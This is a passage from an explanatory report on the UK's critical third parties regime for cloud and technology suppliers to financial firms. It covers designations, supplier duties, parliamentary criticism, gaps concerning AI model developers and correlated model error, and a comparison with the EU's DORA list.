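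The Bank took from the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, the idea that investment managers could use AI to offer more customised products and so reduce correlations. There is less evidence for this idea, and none of these experiments tested it. Investors could receive portfolios tailored to their age and income and still own many of the same shares if one model chose all the portfolios.

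Supervisors could measure some of this directly. Ross and colleagues recommend testing how alike models are across a whole population, as well as testing each model individually. For lending, a supervisor could give every bank's model the same few thousand past loans, whose outcomes are already known, and compare which ones each model gets wrong. That would reveal shared mistakes even if the banks didn't know their models had anything in common.

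## The UK's rules for critical suppliers and the responses to them

UK regulators used to influence a bank's technology suppliers mostly through the bank. If a cloud company's plans for recovering from an attack looked weak, a supervisor could tell the bank to demand better ones, but even a large bank is a small customer of Amazon or Microsoft and may not get them. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which followed the FPC's 2021 conclusion about reliance on a few suppliers, gave regulators direct powers over some of those suppliers. These powers are meant to deal with outages and do very little about correlated error.

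### How a supplier becomes critical

A designation usually starts with a recommendation from the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA, although the Treasury can act without one. According to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024), the Treasury then writes to the supplier, which normally has three months to respond, and consults the regulators. It then expects to decide within another three months. If it designates the supplier, it makes regulations that take effect without a debate or vote in Parliament.

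The legal test is in section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which the 2023 Act amended. The Treasury may designate a supplier only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how much essential activities depend on those services, and how many and what kinds of firms use them.

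A company that sells holiday-booking software to every bank would probably not pass the test, because nothing essential depends on it. A company that runs all the accounts of one small lender would probably fail too, because it is vital to that lender but hardly matters to anyone else. A cloud company that hosts payment systems for several large banks probably would pass. The Treasury would only have to show that an outage could do enough harm to meet the test, not that one was likely.

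The three regulators then jointly oversee the supplier's systemic services, the ones that matter to the financial system as a whole. This oversight doesn't cover unrelated businesses, such as Amazon's shops and films. The Treasury can also remove a designation, usually on the regulators' advice.

### What a designated supplier must do

Every designated supplier has to follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares to the high-level principles that financial firms already follow. The supplier must:

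1. conduct its business with integrity
2. conduct its business with due skill, care and diligence
3. act prudently
4. have effective risk strategies and risk management systems
5. organise and control its affairs responsibly and effectively
6. deal openly and cooperatively with the regulators, and tell them anything they would reasonably expect to know.

These rules are broad enough that a supplier could argue it already meets all of them, but that would be harder to argue about the more specific duties. A supplier has to test its resilience against severe scenarios. It also has to run some exercises jointly with its customers, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA and Bank of England agree new rules for third parties*. A cloud company, for example, might have to show how it would restore a payments database that an attacker had corrupted. Suppliers also have to give the regulators a yearly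 self-assessment of how well they comply.

The supplier reports a major incident in stages, with an early notice, updates and a final account. A bank that learns early that recovery will take all day can switch to its simple fraud rules that morning, before payments pile up. Such reports wouldn't have sped up repairs during Amazon's outage in October 2025, which happened before the company's designation.

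The regulators can collect information, investigate and order a review by outside experts, known as a section 166 report. Claims Journal (2024) likened these reviews to those that financial firms already undergo. The regulators can also censure a supplier publicly or stop it from serving financial firms. They seem unlikely to use this last power against a large cloud company, because it would cause the disruption that the rules exist to prevent. In practice they will probably rely on information, persuasion and the threat of bad publicity.

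### Eighteen months with nobody on the list

The rules took effect on 1 January 2025. The Treasury still had not designated any suppliers a year later, when the Treasury Committee, the group of MPs who scrutinise the Treasury and the financial regulators, finished an inquiry into AI in finance.

Pinsent Masons reported that during the inquiry its chair, Meg Hillier, wrote to Microsoft, Meta, Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. She asked how the companies prepared for failures in their cloud and AI systems, and what designation would mean for them.

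In *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, the Treasury Committee accused the authorities of a "wait-and-see" approach. It recommended that the Bank and the FCA run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks that AI might cause. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, and couldn't see why the Treasury had been so slow to use its powers. The committee added that, if necessary, the FPC should use its own power to make recommendations to the Treasury.

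Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the criticism in a letter of 1 April. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, described two kinds of work relevant to the request for stress tests. The Bank was developing a range of plausible scenarios for how AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and financial markets, so that its wider stress tests would cover them. It was also working with foreign counterparts on simulations to find out when AI trading agents herd and whether giving them different objectives could prevent it. Hansen and Lee found that a change of instructions made their models herd much more, which suggests that objectives are worth studying.

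This work is useful, but it is scenario analysis, which informs the Bank, and the MPs asked for a stress test. In a stress test, firms must work out their own losses or recovery times under a given scenario, and the result can oblige them to act. The cyber and operational test planned for 2027 includes a frontier AI scenario and will partly meet the request, but it concerns disruption to services, while the MPs were worried about markets.

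Breeden also pointed to the AI Consortium, which the Bank and the FCA had set up in May 2025. Its members were working on concentration among model providers, the spread of AI into uses such as credit assessment and trading, the explainability of generative AI, and the possibility of AI speeding up contagion in markets. A separate taskforce of authorities and firms had published a model for dividing security responsibilities between an AI supplier and its financial customers. Without a clear division, both might fail to check for intruders because each assumes the other is doing it.

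The Bank and the MPs were both partly right. The Bank had done a lot of research, and the FPC had judged that firms weren't yet using advanced AI in ways that posed systemic risk. But surveys, roundtables and guidance don't put a duty on any supplier. The FPC also expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly". Designating a supplier takes about six months, so the authorities can't wait until dependence on it is obvious.

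The Treasury published its reply on 16 April, alongside the Bank's. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), it argued that existing rules already required firms to manage the risks of AI, and said it was gathering evidence for designations and expected to make its first decisions that year. It also said it supported safe adoption, not adoption regardless of the risks, according to FIN's *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). A Treasury minister, Lucy Rigby, declined to name the companies under consideration.

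Hillier gave the Bank some credit but was much harsher about the Treasury. Bruce (2026), in *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, quoted her as saying she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia" and that the powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable".

Three months later the Treasury made its first designations. If it kept to its usual timetable, it opened the process around January 2026, the month of the MPs' report. Treasury officials were already gathering evidence in December, so the MPs may have sped up the designations but probably didn't prompt them.

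### The nine suppliers

The Treasury announced the first four designations on 10 July 2026, and they took effect on 13 July. Each applies to a particular legal entity, such as Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, not to the whole corporate group. Five more followed on 17 November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

| Supplier | Designated | Main business with financial firms |
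|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | July 2026 | Cloud computing |
| Google Cloud | July 2026 | Cloud computing |
| Microsoft | July 2026 | Cloud computing and software |
| Oracle | July 2026 | Cloud computing and databases |
| BlackRock | November 2026 | Aladdin, a platform for managing investments |
| Bloomberg | November 2026 | Market data and trading tools |
| Bottomline | November 2026 | Payment software |
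| Broadridge | November 2026 | Processing of trades and investor communications |
| Form3 | November 2026 | Payment processing |

None of the nine is a standalone AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The Treasury expects the list to stay short, although the law doesn't limit its length.

The regulators have begun to work out who should pay for the oversight. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) describes a consultation, open until 19 January 2027, on how to calculate fees. The regulators are asking for income figures from designated suppliers and from others that think they are likely to be designated. An AI developer that expects to be designated could therefore submit its figures now, though it has little reason to.

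### Whether the rules cover AI models

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to large language models through their clouds, including models that other companies developed. Whether the regulators oversee those sales depends on which services the Treasury considers material. The Treasury designates a whole company, but identifies the material services in a letter to the company that the public can't see. Neither the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* nor the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) lists those services.

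The legal test doesn't exclude AI models. The regulators review the list of material services periodically, so they could add a model service later without a new designation. For now, the list is much more likely to include computing, storage and databases, since payments already depend on them. A bank that runs a model in one of these clouds would still benefit from the rules, because the model needs the cloud's computers to run.

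This oversight doesn't extend to developers that sell directly to banks. If one bank uses an Anthropic model through Amazon's cloud and another buys the same model from Anthropic, the first bank's supplier is under oversight, at least for the machines, but the second bank's isn't. If Anthropic withdrew the model because of a security flaw, both banks would lose it, and regulators would have no powers over Anthropic under these rules. The gap is sizeable, since most firms in the Cambridge survey used OpenAI's models.

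There is a reasonable case for leaving the developers off the list for now. An outage at one of them probably wouldn't stop payments yet, so it is hard to call it a threat to financial stability. Designation would also take up developers' and regulators' time that might be better spent on the cloud providers. But if banks start to rely on one model for fraud checks or payments within a year, regulators will need to know that developer's weaknesses before then.

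Breeden told the MPs that the Treasury could designate an AI provider if a failure of its services would threaten financial stability. The Treasury Committee welcomed the July designations but thought the government might need to add specific AI firms as their use in finance grew, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

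The government may also gain power over AI developers through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In October 2026 it proposed a new clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) described the discretion this would give the government as very broad. The power would stem from concern about national security as much as about banks, and could apply to a developer that the Treasury never considered critical to finance.

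### What the rules leave alone

The regulators can make a cloud company more reliable, but these rules don't limit how many banks use it. In the earlier example, ten banks that shared a provider all failed together about once in 16 months. If oversight halved the provider's failures, all ten would still fail together, but only about once in two years and nine months.

Oversight could even increase concentration. A bank choosing between a designated cloud provider and a smaller rival might see the designated one as safer because regulators are watching it. To discourage this, the regulators have stressed that designation is not the same as authorisation, and their rules forbid suppliers from presenting it as an endorsement, but a cautious purchasing manager may still treat it as one.

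Banks also keep all their existing duties, including vetting their suppliers, managing the risks and planning for a failure, whoever oversees the supplier. They should get better information, because a designated supplier has to share more with its customers. From 2027, banks will also have to give regulators more detail about the third parties they rely on, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. If those reports go far enough down the supply chain, supervisors could find out whether a bank's main tool and its backup run on the same model.

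The rules cover almost none of the risk from correlated error. For example, many investment managers use BlackRock's Aladdin to measure the risks in their portfolios. They would struggle to trade if it stopped working, and the regulators now have powers to make that less likely. But if Aladdin ran without interruption and underestimated the risk of some type of bond, many of its users might buy too much of that bond, and BlackRock would have no disruption to report.

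The PRA's 2023 principles for managing model risk, which it wrote with AI in mind, are more relevant to the problem. They require banks to test and monitor the models they use. But each bank does this on its own, so it can find its model acceptable without knowing whether its competitors' models fail on the same loans.

### What suppliers and banks wanted

None of the first four suppliers objected publicly. Microsoft said it was fully committed to complying, and Amazon said it supported the authorities' objectives and would follow the applicable rules. Google Cloud was confident that the regime could improve resilience, given "effective implementation and meaningful industry engagement". Oracle expressed support and mentioned innovation and growth. These statements appeared in the regulators' own press release, where companies rarely criticise a new regulator, so they are weak evidence of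 how the suppliers will respond to expensive demands.

The regulators received 62 responses to their consultation before the final rules, and found that suppliers and financial firms often disagreed. Suppliers wanted to limit the cost of compliance, while firms wanted suppliers to be more accountable and to share more information. Banks have an interest in both because they remain responsible for services that they can't inspect properly themselves.

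UK Finance, the trade association for banks, gave evidence to the Treasury Committee in May 2025, alongside representatives of insurers and of firms in wholesale markets. Its members buy services from critical suppliers and have to absorb or pass on any oversight costs that those suppliers add to their prices.

The trade association techUK, whose members include large cloud companies, has focused instead on whether Britain should worry that foreign companies own so much of its technology. According to Wraight, it argued in November 2026 that sovereignty depends on control and choice rather than on who owns a supplier.

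This is mostly right for outages. A British-owned cloud that hosted every bank would be just as dangerous if it failed, and a bank that can move its work quickly has little reason to care who owns its supplier. But ownership matters if a foreign government orders a supplier to stop serving British customers. Several American clouds could receive the same order at once, so being able to switch between them wouldn't help. techUK's members also have a commercial interest in the argument, because the American companies would lose business under rules that favoured British ownership.

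### The EU's longer list

The European Union has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which also began to apply in January 2025. Insurance Journal's *Amazon, Google Named by EU Among ‘Critical’ Tech Providers for Finance Industry* (2025) reported that EU authorities designated 19 companies in November 2025. The UK designated its first four about eight months later.

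The UK and EU lists both include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Bloomberg. According to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*, the EU's list also includes telecoms companies such as Deutsche Telekom, data centre operators such as Equinix, and IT consultancies such as Accenture and Capgemini. BlackRock, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 are only on the UK's list. Like the UK's, the EU's first list has no standalone AI developer.

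Part of the difference comes from the data the authorities used. EU financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts, and the authorities started from those registers when choosing which suppliers to designate, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. A register can reveal a company that few people associate with finance, such as a data centre owner. The UK has relied more on its regulators' judgement, and its firms will not start more detailed reporting until 2027.

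A cloud company on both lists could face two sets of tests and questions about the same data centres. Bloomberg's European director, Constantin Cotzias, said after the company's UK designation that "a coherent global approach will be key". The UK regulators have signed an agreement to coordinate and share information for this purpose. It should also help during an outage, because both sets of authorities will contact the same engineers if a fault occurs in a cloud region that serves both London and Frankfurt.
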